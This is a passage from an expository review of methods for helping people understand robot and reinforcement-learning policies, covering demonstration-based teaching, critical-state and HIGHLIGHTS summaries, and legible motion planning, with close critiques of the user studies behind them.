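People did best on hard tests when they had seen complex runs, which would also happen if they were copying. Lee and colleagues looked for signs of copying in some participants' written comments. Two people independently classified the comments. They classified 32 percent of the comments from the first experiment as goal inference, compared with 68 percent from the second, where people saw more runs. More examples may therefore encourage people to look for the robot's objective, although the two experiments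 also differed in which runs people saw. The tutorials explained that the agent weighs certain features, which probably encouraged inference in both experiments.

### Choosing runs by what the learner may believe

For the 2022 study, Lee and colleagues replaced the one-action deviations with routes that a person might actually expect. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with the set of rewards the learner might believe in, such as all those under which steps have a cost.
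2. Draw a sample from this set. For each reward in the sample, calculate the route that someone who believed in it would expect on each available floor.
3. Compare these routes with the robot's real ones to get constraints on the reward.
4. Show the run that shrinks the set most, measured by its size before the run divided by its size after it.
5. Update the set and repeat until no run would shrink it further.

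For the watcher who thinks mud costs between 2 and 10, the ratio in step 4 is 4 for the 4-step detour and 1.33 for the 8-step detour. The algorithm finds these values only if the sample includes someone who would be surprised. If the sample contains costs of 3, 5, 6 and 7, nobody in it expects the robot to make the 8-step detour, so the algorithm assigns no value to that run.

Lee and colleagues combined this with *feature scaffolding*, which introduces a few features at a time. In their delivery game, the robot could also recharge. The early runs involve only mud and steps, the next only charging and steps, and the last all three. The program always teaches at least two features together, since only their relative weights matter.

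The model of beliefs can also be used to measure *test difficulty*. A test is harder when a smaller share of the learner's belief leads to the right prediction. For the watcher whose belief covers costs from 2 to 10, that share is 25 percent on the floor with the detour of 4 and 75 percent on the floor with the detour of 8. So the run that would teach her most is also the one she is most likely to predict wrongly. The 2021 study used a simpler measure that depended only on the run. In both studies, people did much worse as tests got harder by that study's measure.

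| Difficulty | Correct in 2021, measured from the run alone | Correct in 2022, measured with beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89% | 86% |
| Medium | 68% | 71% |
| Hard | 36% | 40% |

People were also less confident on harder tests. But Lee and colleagues didn't compare the two measures on the same tests, so these figures don't show that taking beliefs into account improved the measure. The program also assumed that after the demonstrations everybody knew only whether each feature added to the reward or reduced it, rather than modeling each person's beliefs separately.

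### Better on hard tests, worse on easy ones

Lee and colleagues tested whether the new method taught people more than a baseline, their 2021 method with one-action deviations. They recruited 216 people, assigned them to four groups, and excluded four people with extremely poor results. Everyone saw the same number of runs, and in theory each set of runs left equally few possible rewards by the end.

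Averaged over both kinds of feature scaffolding, people taught with the new method got 44 percent of the hard tests right, compared with 37 percent for the baseline (p = 0.048). On easy tests they scored 83 percent, compared with 90 percent for the baseline (p = 0.002). The two effects canceled out, leaving no significant difference overall. Lee and colleagues also found no significant effect of feature scaffolding (p = 0.18), perhaps because the games had only three features.

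The results for the four separate groups are more revealing.

| How the program chose the runs | Feature scaffolding | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled beliefs | yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |
| Sampled beliefs | no | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| One-action deviations | yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| One-action deviations | no | 91% | 39% | 67% |

The whole loss on easy tests comes from the group that saw surprising runs without feature scaffolding. With feature scaffolding, people taught by the new method did as well as anyone on easy tests and scored highest on hard ones. Feature scaffolding raised easy-test scores by 16 points under the new method and lowered them by 3 points under the old one, and the null result for scaffolding is an average of these two effects.

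Surprising examples may work only if the lesson starts gently, but this needs a new experiment. The best group's advantage over the others on all tests was not significant. The group that did badly on easy tests also saw runs chosen by a slightly different rule. The algorithm would otherwise have chosen fewer runs than the other groups saw, so in two of the three games the researchers had it choose runs with 70 percent of the maximum gain. This adjustment may partly explain the group's poor result.

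Surprising demonstrations also took more effort to learn from. People taught with the new method rated the lesson as more demanding, replayed the demonstrations slightly more often, and took longer on the tests. The group that had both the new method and feature scaffolding reported the most mental effort.

### Giving every belief a probability

The 2022 algorithm rules rewards out completely, as exact inference does. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein use probabilities instead in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, a chapter of the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They start from the user's current belief and give each action a score:

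score(s, a) = P(a | s, R\*) ÷ average of P(a | s, R)

R\* is the robot's true reward, and the average is over rewards R drawn from the user's belief. The score is high if the action is likely under the true reward but the user didn't expect it. If the robot always takes the best route, its crossing on the floor with the detour of 4 gets a score of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, and its crossing on the floor with the detour of 8 gets 1.33, the same ratios as before. But in the chapter, the robot's choices are slightly random, which would make both scores less extreme.

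The program then plans the demonstration with the highest total score, counting later actions slightly less. The highest total doesn't always teach the user the most, because by Bayes' rule, each action she sees multiplies her belief in the true reward by its score. Two actions that score 9 and 1 have a higher total than two that score 4 each, but they multiply her belief by 9 instead of 16.

The score can also favor unrepresentative behavior. Suppose the robot would take an action 20 percent of the time, but the user expects it only 5 percent of the time. That action scores 4, while an action with a probability of 80 percent under both the true reward and her expectations scores only 1. A program that maximizes the total could therefore demonstrate something the robot seldom does.

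In a small simulated world with three goals, the method taught each goal's reward more accurately than demonstrations from the usual model of a slightly random expert. Choudhury and colleagues have not yet tested it on people or compared it with other machine-teaching methods. Its main advantage is that the true reward doesn't have to be on a list of candidates prepared in advance.

### Checking what the learner took in

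Each of these programs estimates what the watcher should believe after a demonstration, but she may have missed the point of it. In 2024, Lee and colleagues added tests to find out. They divide the lesson into small facts about the reward, such as an upper limit on the cost of mud, and teach a few related ones at a time:

1. The robot demonstrates the facts, choosing runs that the learner probably doesn't expect.
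2. She predicts its route in a new layout, which looks different from the demonstrations and contains distracting clutter.
3. If she is right, the next group of facts begins. If she is wrong, she sees how her route differs from the robot's.
4. She then gets another demonstration of the fact she missed, with as little clutter as possible, and another test.
5. If she fails again, further tests and corrections follow until she gets one right.

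After every demonstration and answer, the program updates its model of her beliefs, the particle filter described earlier.

If the watcher predicts the wrong route, the program doesn't have to guess which alternative she has in mind. Suppose she has seen the robot cross one muddy cell rather than take a 4-step detour, but still predicts that it will take a 6-step detour. The program can show her predicted route next to the robot's own, so she can see that the robot treats crossing a muddy cell as no worse than a 6-step detour. The program can also return to the run she misunderstood.

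Lee and colleagues tried this on 206 people. They excluded one who made no mistakes in the tests during the lesson and one who needed unusually many attempts, which left 68 in each of three groups. Everyone learned the delivery game and a harder skateboard game. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group.

| Lesson | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations chosen in advance with the 2022 method | 0.42 |
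| The same approach, with tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Full loop, with extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant (p = 0.027). It came mostly from the skateboard game, where average regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The averages imply that regret in the delivery game fell from about 0.22 to 0.15. Lee and colleagues weight each step in this game at 0.21, so the full loop reduced regret by the equivalent of about a third of a step. The skateboard game is harder to reason about because whether to fetch the skateboard depends on how far away it is and how far it is from the goal.

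Lee's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), adds two details that weaken the result. When Lee scored the answers simply as right or wrong, there were no significant differences. The full loop may therefore have made people's mistakes less severe without making them much rarer. The researchers also ran the full loop first, to find out how many demonstrations and tests to give the other groups. As a result, they couldn't randomly assign people to all three groups at the same time, so the groups may have differed from the start.

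People in the full loop also didn't feel they understood the robot any better than the others did. In the skateboard game, those who got tests and corrections but no extra demonstrations rated the lesson as harder to use than those who only watched did. Several asked for more demonstrations, presumably because the corrections revealed a misunderstanding but didn't help them resolve it.

### Does the order matter, or the feedback?

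The evidence for careful ordering is weak. Reversing the sequence had no effect in 2021, though the description leaves some doubt about how different the two sequences were. In 2022, feature scaffolding had no effect on average, and choosing runs by sampled beliefs improved results on hard tests but worsened them on easy ones. The 2024 result is better evidence for tests and feedback than for ordering, because the group that only watched already had a lesson designed with the 2022 method. Adding tests and feedback improved on that lesson, at least as measured by regret.

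It is less clear which part of the loop helped, because the middle group wasn't significantly different from either of the others. Taken at face value, tests and corrections account for 0.13 of the 0.18 improvement, and the extra demonstrations and tests for the remaining 0.05.

Practice is another possible explanation. People in the two groups with tests had to find routes during the lesson, as everyone did in the final test, while the people who only watched had no such practice. Educational psychologists have long known that answering questions helps people remember what they have learned, and Lee and colleagues cite this *testing effect* as a reason for their design. If this effect explains most of the gain, a much simpler program that gave everyone the same tests and showed the right answers might do almost as well.

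Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would present the demonstrations in a carefully chosen order to half the participants and in a random order to the rest, and give half of each group tests with feedback. This would show whether order matters and whether it still matters when people get feedback. The second would give some participants the extra demonstrations that the program had chosen for somebody else's mistakes. If they learned as much as people who got demonstrations chosen for their own mistakes, modeling the individual learner would not be worth the added complexity.

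Until then, someone designing a lesson about a robot would do better to add a few questions and correct people's answers than to perfect the order of the examples. This is also safer, because a wrong answer reveals a misunderstanding that the designer didn't anticipate, whereas choosing the order in advance depends on correctly guessing what people will misunderstand.

### Telling people the weights as well

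At the end of each game in the 2024 study, Lee asked people to guess the weights. Depending on the group and game, only 52 to 59 percent got the signs right, meaning they knew what the robot seeks and what it avoids. Lee was surprised and concluded that people probably don't carry out IRL the way the model does. The question may have caused some of the errors, since somebody who thinks of mud as a penalty of 3 could easily write 3 instead of −3. But if people have trouble inferring even the signs from a lesson designed to teach them, the robot could state the signs directly.

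Stating the weights seems to work in small worlds. Lee cites a study by Sanneman and Shah in which people who were told the weights did better than those who saw demonstrations, in both tasks. But the demonstrations came from states where the best action was much better than the worst, and they weren't chosen to help a learner infer the reward, so the study doesn't show that stated weights are better than demonstrations chosen for that purpose. Lee and colleagues also cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues, which suggests that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

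Lee designed an experiment to compare the options, using the same two games as before. One group got the weights as a bar chart with numbers, another went through the full loop, and a third got both. Comparing the third group with the first isolates what the lesson adds for someone who already knows the reward. *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) continues this line of work.

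Such a person still has to plan. In each new layout of the skateboard game, she would have to compare walking directly to the goal with walking to the board and riding from there. Demonstrations could save her some of this work by showing how far the robot will go to fetch the board.

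## Can a summary of the moments that matter most convey a policy?

Someone who only supervises a robot may not need to infer its objective. A safety driver has to know whether the car will brake when the vehicle ahead does, but she doesn't have to know how it trades comfort against speed. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, argue that she can learn most of what she needs from a few *critical states*, where the robot's choice of action matters a great deal. A car is in a critical state when the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, because it has to slow down immediately. It is not in one on an empty highway, where steering slightly to the left or right doesn't affect the outcome.

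Critical states are rarely the near-ties that best teach an objective. Suppose the delivery robot's straight route to the door now crosses an open stairwell, where it would fall and lose 100, and going around adds 2 steps. The robot goes around, for a total of −7 instead of −105. From this, a watcher learns only that a fall is at least as bad as 2 steps, which she surely assumed already. But if she has to decide whether to leave the robot alone in the building, seeing what it does at the stairwell is more useful to her than seeing what it does at the mud.

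### How to measure what matters

Most measures of importance start from *action values*. The value of an action in a state is the expected total reward if the robot takes that action and then follows its policy. The robot learns to estimate these values during training. Here are three situations on a road, with three possible actions in each.

| Situation | Action values | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
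|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lane | 10, 9.5, 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Car ahead brakes | 10, −50, −60 | 43.3 | 70 | 60 |
| Obstacle, free on both sides | 10, 10, −60 | 23.3 | 70 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues subtract the average action's value from the best action's value, so a state is critical if acting at random would turn out much worse than acting well. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) subtracts the worst value, which measures how bad a mistake could be. On that measure, the obstacle matters as much as the braking car, although the robot has two safe actions at the obstacle and only one with the braking car. If we subtract the second-best value instead, the obstacle matters even less than the empty lane, because the robot loses nothing by passing on the other side.

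Each measure can mislead. A car can almost always steer into the barrier, so best minus worst may be large in nearly every state on a highway. Amir and Amir admit that their measure may not make sense when there are many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one. The average depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the list contained the fatal action twice under different names, the obstacle's score would rise from 23.3 to 35. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used the second-best value for the video game Pac-Man because several redundant actions in the game always have low values.

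Huang and colleagues also define a measure that needs no action values. *Entropy* is high when a policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions and low when it concentrates it on a few, so they count a state as critical if the entropy is low. If the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to its value, the entropy is 1.47 bits in the empty lane, practically 0 for the braking car and 1 bit for the obstacle. This ranks the situations in the same order as best minus average. But entropy can be almost the same for high and moderate stakes, because it would also be practically 0 if the braking car's values were 10, 0 and 0.

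The entropy measure works only if training rewards the policy for acting randomly wherever the choice makes little difference. Other training methods may produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable even when the policy was trained suitably, because a policy can exploit quirks of the simulator. For example, if the simulator ignores any steering beyond a limit, the policy can vary its commands beyond that limit and look random while always turning equally sharply.

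### Avoiding ten copies of the same scene

The states with the highest scores often resemble each other. To avoid showing ten examples of a car braking, Huang and colleagues run the policy for 10,000 time steps, keep the most critical 10 percent of states, and group them into ten clusters by similarity. They then show what the policy does in the most critical state of each cluster. They measure similarity by the activity in the last hidden layer of the policy's neural network. If that activity is nearly the same for a cyclist and a parked car, the two may end up in the same cluster, and viewers will see only one of them.

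Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, collects short clips of important states while the agent plays. In their Pac-Man experiments, it went through 50 games and kept five clips, each 40 states long and ending ten states after the important state. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the summary, a clip of the new state replaces the clip of the least important one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the new state's importance with that of the most similar state in the summary instead.

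Suppose a summary has room for three clips. Two show narrow escapes from a ghost, with importance 90 and 85, and one shows Pac-Man reaching a power pellet, with importance 40. The agent then has another narrow escape, with importance 88. HIGHLIGHTS replaces the pellet clip and ends up with three escapes. If the new escape most resembles the one with importance 85, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV replaces that escape and keeps the pellet clip. This rule protects variety already in the summary, but doesn't always create it. If the three clips had all been escapes, a pellet clip with importance 40 would have had to be more important than one of them to replace it.

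### Do people notice wrong actions and missing scenes?

Huang and colleagues expect people to use critical states before and after deploying a robot. Before deployment, a person looks at the scenes the robot treats as critical. She should reject the robot if it does the wrong thing in one of them, if some of the scenes are harmless, or if an important scene is missing. If she accepts it, she should later take control only in important situations of a kind the summary did not include.

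To find out whether people do this, Huang and colleagues recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a study with the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a ball. They composed the summaries by hand so that each contained at most one kind of error. One group saw only correct critical states, with the ball about to reach the paddle. Others saw a summary with a wrong action, a missing critical state, or a state that wasn't critical. A comparison group was told only that the policy wins 95 percent of the time.

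People who saw a wrong action trusted the robot less, were less willing to deploy it, and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). Leaving out a critical state or including a harmless one did not significantly worsen these ratings. After either of these errors, people tended to take control more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Even among those who saw the correct summary, almost half chose to take control in a critical state similar to one the robot had handled well.

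With only about 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed moderate effects. Still, missing scenes should be harder to notice than wrong actions, because viewers have to think of the missing scenes themselves. A missing scene is also weak evidence against the robot, since a summary of ten scenes has to leave out many that the robot handles well. Huang and colleagues also suggest that, because Pong is so simple, people may have assumed the robot would cope with situations they hadn't seen.

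### Taking control from the worse driver

In their second study, Huang and colleagues used two policies, both neural networks they had trained to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps on average. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640. These averages differ little, but the second policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle.

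Sixty people saw both policies. One group saw ten critical states for each, another saw random states, and a third watched a minute of ordinary driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine scenes, seven of them critical. Only the group that had seen critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The size of this difference also varied significantly among the groups (interaction p = 0.005). Overall, people who had seen critical states were less inclined to take control from either policy.

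The interaction's p-value is probably too small. Its 777 degrees of freedom imply that the test accounted for each person's general tendency to take control but otherwise treated all 840 answers (60 people, two policies, seven scenes) as independent. Someone who distrusts one policy is likely to want to take control from it in several scenes, so the test counts that distrust several times. When people rated how much they trusted each policy, the corresponding effect was not significant (p = 0.1).

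The test also combined all seven critical scenes, although the worse policy could handle some of them. The result therefore shows that people were warier of the worse policy, which is useful before deployment, but not that they knew when to take control.

### Picking the better player

Amir and Amir tested whether people could tell which of two Pac-Man agents was better. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched pairs of summaries and chose the agent they wanted to play for them, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice.

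The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, which would, for example, raise a success rate of 60 percent to 78 percent. The difference was significant only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. Compared with the opening clips from the agent's play, HIGHLIGHTS raised the odds twelvefold. The opening clips were most misleading in what should have been the easiest comparison, between the best and the worst agent. People's comments suggest that they saw the best agent taking risks early on and thought it wouldn't last.

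A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which produces more varied summaries. The odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Variety helped most in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, where the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.007). People often explained their choices by saying they had seen a ghost catch the weaker agent, or the other agent eat a ghost.

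In that experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers feel they have seen enough because they don't know what the summary left out. So a designer can't tell whether a summary works by asking people how well they understand the agent.

These experiments also didn't test whether people could predict what the agents would do next. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the early studies mainly tested whether people could judge an agent's skill and decide whether to trust it. Someone can see that one agent plays better without being able to predict its moves. To help people predict an agent's actions, a teacher may do better with the summaries Lage and colleagues studied, which contain the states from which a learner can best reconstruct the policy.

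### Showing where two policies differ

Separate summaries can also waste space when someone is choosing between two agents. If two cars both brake for pedestrians, each summary may show this, and the viewer learns nothing about how the cars differ. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) therefore propose summarizing the states where the two agents would act differently.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) applied a related idea to a robot that changes after feedback. 280 people corrected an agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava on a small grid. A program then searched a set of policies trained beforehand and proposed the new policy that best matched the corrections. Three of the four groups saw the old and new policies side by side and could accept or reject the change. One group saw both on the board where they had given feedback, one on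 a random board, and one on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The fourth group saw no demonstration and had to accept every update.

| | Correct choices, same board | Correct choices, greatest contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates, judged on the feedback board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Harmful updates, judged over 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People who saw the same board again accepted most updates that were harmful overall. The demonstration reassured them because their corrections had often improved the agent on that board. Showing the board with the greatest contrast worked much better for catching harmful updates (p = 0.0002), and it also did better than a random board over all updates. People who saw it ended up with agents that scored 9.8 points on average, compared with 9.0 for those who saw random boards and 8.1 for those who had to accept every update.

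Despite this advantage, all three groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and those who had seen the same board gave higher ratings for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of their feedback. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that people can see both what their corrections changed and what else changed with them.

The program used the task's true scoring rule, which the participants also knew, to find the greatest contrast. An engineer checking whether a robot has learned the right objective may not have such a rule. She would then have to rely on the robot's own estimates of what matters, as HIGHLIGHTS and critical states do.

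### When the robot misjudges what matters

Suppose the delivery robot can't detect glass and is heading for a glass door. Stopping is really worth 9.5 and driving on is worth −90, a difference of 99.5. But the robot estimates the value of driving on at 10, so by its own estimates the choice makes a difference of only 0.5. The program therefore treats the scene like the empty lane and leaves it out, and people who watch the summary won't see the robot drive into the glass.

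If the robot instead mistakenly valued stopping at −60, the difference would be 70. The scene would probably be included in the summary, and any viewer could see the robot heading for the door. A summary based on the robot's own values can therefore expose a strong preference for the wrong action, but it leaves out situations where the robot wrongly estimates that little is at stake. In the Pong study, people reacted strongly to wrong actions and hardly at all to missing scenes, so viewers are unlikely to notice these omissions.

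Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem. In their first experiment, people clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best agent. This may be because the other two agents had less accurate action values, which would make important states harder to pick out, or because weak agents have few skills to show, so all their summaries look much the same.

The driving study is somewhat more encouraging. The worse policy treated at least two harmless scenes as critical, and its other critical states were simpler than those of the better policy. People who saw these states became warier, so viewers can apparently recognize an inexperienced robot from its summary. But the summary doesn't let them tell which situations the robot will fail in. Huang and colleagues suspect that a policy with senseless critical states will fail in unfamiliar situations even if it does well in training,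 but they didn't test this.

More training doesn't solve the problem if the reward is wrong. If the delivery robot's reward contains no penalty for scratching the floor, the robot may learn perfectly accurate values and still treat scratches as unimportant. Its summary could show ten sensible decisions at stairwells and doors while the robot scratches the floor in every scene the program left out.

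The program also chooses only from states that the robot reached during recording. A cautious car that brakes early rarely gets close to a collision, so its summary may show little about how it handles emergencies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that partly addresses this problem by showing how an agent would behave if the situations it meets changed after training.

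Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance estimates of several agents. If another delivery robot can detect glass, its values will mark the door as critical, and the program can show what the first robot does there. But this doesn't help if all the robots have the same sensors or the same faulty reward. People can also choose the scenes. This is feasible at least for simple tasks, since participants in the Pong study largely agreed on which two of six states were critical before they saw any policy. Such scenes could also be used as questions in a test of the robot.

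### Knowing what a robot does without knowing why

A robot would go around the stairwell whether the penalty for falling was 10, 100 or 1,000. Someone who sees this knows what to expect at the next stairwell, but can't tell how long a detour the robot would take to avoid it. This may be why, in Sanneman and Shah's study, stating the weights worked better than demonstrations of this kind.

A critical state reveals something about the objective if the watcher could have expected a different choice. In an example from Huang's thesis, a robot can move only up or right across a grid and gets more reward at a dark blue goal than at a light blue one. The choice matters much in only one state. When the robot moves up in that state, the watcher learns which goal it prefers, though not by how much.

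Septon and colleagues tested directly whether people could infer an agent's priorities. After seeing several scenes, participants judged, for instance, whether a simulated car prioritized speeding up, changing lanes, or both equally. Some groups saw scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and others saw scenes drawn at random from the agent's ordinary behavior. Half the groups also saw a *reward decomposition*, a bar chart that divides an action's expected reward into parts, such as the reward for speed and the reward for changing lanes. The agent must learn a separate value for each part during training.

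Choosing scenes with HIGHLIGHTS helped participants who had no bar charts in a Pac-Man task with 159 people and three agents (p = 0.002). It made no significant difference in a driving task with 127 people and four simulated cars. The bar charts helped in both tasks, and combining them with HIGHLIGHTS gave no significant further benefit overall. The results for a car that got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes show how hard it can be to infer priorities from behavior.

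| What people saw | Correct about this car |
|---|---|
| Random scenes | 18% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% |
| Random scenes with bar charts | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS with bar charts | 55% |

There were three possible answers, and people who saw only the car's behavior did no better than guessing. A car that prioritizes speed also has to change lanes to overtake in traffic, so its behavior probably fitted both priorities. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS with charts did best here, but with so few participants, their advantage over people who saw charts with random scenes may be due to chance.

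The charts had an unfair advantage, because the task asked for almost exactly the information they displayed. The groups with charts also saw still images while the others watched videos, so the charts were not the only difference between the groups. Earlier work had combined HIGHLIGHTS with *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's decision. According to Septon and colleagues, the maps helped little, partly because people found them hard to interpret. A passenger who knows that a car's decision depends on the truck ahead still doesn't know whether the car is trying to avoid the truck or overtake it.

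Even someone who identifies an agent's priorities correctly may not know its reward function. One of the Pac-Man agents got 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, yet it mostly went after ordinary pills because the maze was full of them. A viewer who concluded that it prioritized ordinary pills would be right about that maze but could easily be wrong about one with few pills and many ghosts.

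Recent work replaces the clips with text. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to summarize an agent's behavior from descriptions of 50 runs, for example that it follows the wall on its right until it meets an obstacle. Of 192 people, 75.5 percent preferred the text to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video, but they did not do significantly better with the text when matching a summary to one of three agents. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, present a later version of the method and report the same preference. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends policy summaries to teams of agents. In a study, 20 people rated its summaries slightly more complete than a baseline, but no other rating differed significantly.

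Some participants in the 2025 study liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. However, the language model had only a record of the agent's observations, actions and score, so any reasons it gave were inferences from behavior, as a viewer's would be. It also wrote that one agent frequently checked for walls, and none of the experts who reviewed that summary agreed. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than the one used, GPT-4 Turbo, but they would still have to infer reasons from the same record. Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each statement. Viewers could then check whether the agent behaves as described, though not whether it does so for the stated reason.

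## Should the robot change its motion or only choose where to act?

A program that picks near-ties, surprising runs or critical states chooses only which situation to show, and the robot behaves as it would with nobody watching. But when a person and a robot are clearing a table together, the situation is already fixed. If the robot has to reach for one of two bottles standing side by side, the person wants to know which one before their hands collide. The robot can still choose how to reach. *Legible motion* lets an observer tell the robot's goal early, even if a more direct movement would take less effort.

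### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. When two bottles stand side by side, a hand that reaches straight for the right one is predictable, but for most of the way it could equally be reaching for the left one. Swinging out to the right first is less predictable but more legible, because it shows the goal sooner.

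Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, calculate both properties from a cost C, which represents what the observer thinks the robot tries to keep low, such as the length of its path. The predictability score is e^(−C), so the cheapest path is the most predictable. To score legibility, the robot needs to estimate how likely the observer thinks each goal G is at every moment:

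P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(−(cost so far + lowest cost from here to G)) ÷ e^(−lowest cost from the start to G)

A goal loses probability when the path so far would be a wasteful way to reach it. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G\* over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) gives more weight to early moments. It can simply be the time remaining.

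Suppose the delivery robot is on a clean floor with two doors, both four rows ahead. One is two columns to the left and the other two columns to the right. The robot is heading for the right-hand door, but its watcher initially thinks each door is equally likely to be its goal.

| Route | Steps | Probability after 1 step | After 4 steps | After 5 steps | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead first, then right | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
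| Right first, then ahead | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Both routes are as short as possible, so they are equally predictable, and the robot loses nothing by choosing the legible one. It has to give up some predictability only when there is a single best path, as with a straight reach for a bottle.

Dragan and Srinivasa's program starts from the most predictable path and adjusts it repeatedly to raise the legibility score. These adjustments bend the path away from the other goal, even though the program has no explicit instruction to exaggerate. But if the true goal is the middle one of three, the direct path is the most legible, because any swerve would suggest a neighboring goal. The program may also bring the robot closer to an obstacle than people expect, if that makes the goal clearer.

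### How soon people named the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them slow videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person moving toward one of two nearby objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones (p = 0.019), while random guesses at random times would average 2.5. The type of movement explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores, possibly because the movements didn't differ much. By the program's measure, HERB's two paths had legibility scores of 0.67 and 0.63.

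Other participants drew the path they expected and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. The predictable movements scored 0.8 points higher on average, but not for HERB. For the person, the paper reports a corrected p-value of 0.28 as significant, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

To find out what had gone wrong with HERB, the researchers asked five more people how they thought it would reach, and got five different answers. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object if it came straight in, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A robot can't calculate what looks efficient to an observer without an accurate model of what she thinks it can do. *SLOT-V* (2022) points out that designers of legible motion usually write this observer model by hand, and proposes learning it instead.

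### When exaggeration stops helping

In a scene with two goals, the program can raise its legibility score indefinitely by making the swerve larger. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore capped the path's cost, and they call this limit a *trust region*. They tested seven caps with 297 people who watched the dot. People named the goal sooner and more accurately as the cap rose to 40, but raising it further, up to 320, brought no more improvement.

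The researchers expected performance to fall at the highest caps, but it didn't. With a large swerve, however, most people answered at the very start, so the test missed any later confusion. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a movement before naming the goal. They were more confident and more often correct with a cap of 40 than with 320 or with no exaggeration. Those who saw the largest swerve were also more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. The program couldn't account for this possibility, because its observer model divides probability only among the listed goals.

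Robots also have to be legible to people who work with them, not just to people watching videos. Dragan (2015) reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that predictable and legible motion made a physical task with a robot go better and more fluently, and increased people's trust and comfort. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), legible motion can prompt people to give a learning robot more informative feedback, but researchers know little about how it affects the corrections people make.

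Definitions of legibility have changed little. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still measures it by the probability of the true goal, with more weight on early moments, and warns that exaggeration can reduce predictability. Recent work gives designers more control over the trade-off between legibility and predictability. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses generative models to adjust how clearly a movement expresses the robot's goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans for several observers at once, and its motion can be deliberately illegible, so an observer who knows this is possible has less reason to trust a swerve as a sign of the robot's goal.

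### A detour that overstates the cost of mud

The same idea applies to robots that make a sequence of decisions. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, have the demonstrator plan with two things in view, its position in the world and the observer's current belief:

reward for showing = ordinary reward + κ × increase in the observer's belief in the true reward

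κ specifies how much reward the demonstrator will give up to be understood. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes related work on legible Markov decision processes, which also build the observer's beliefs into the robot's planning.

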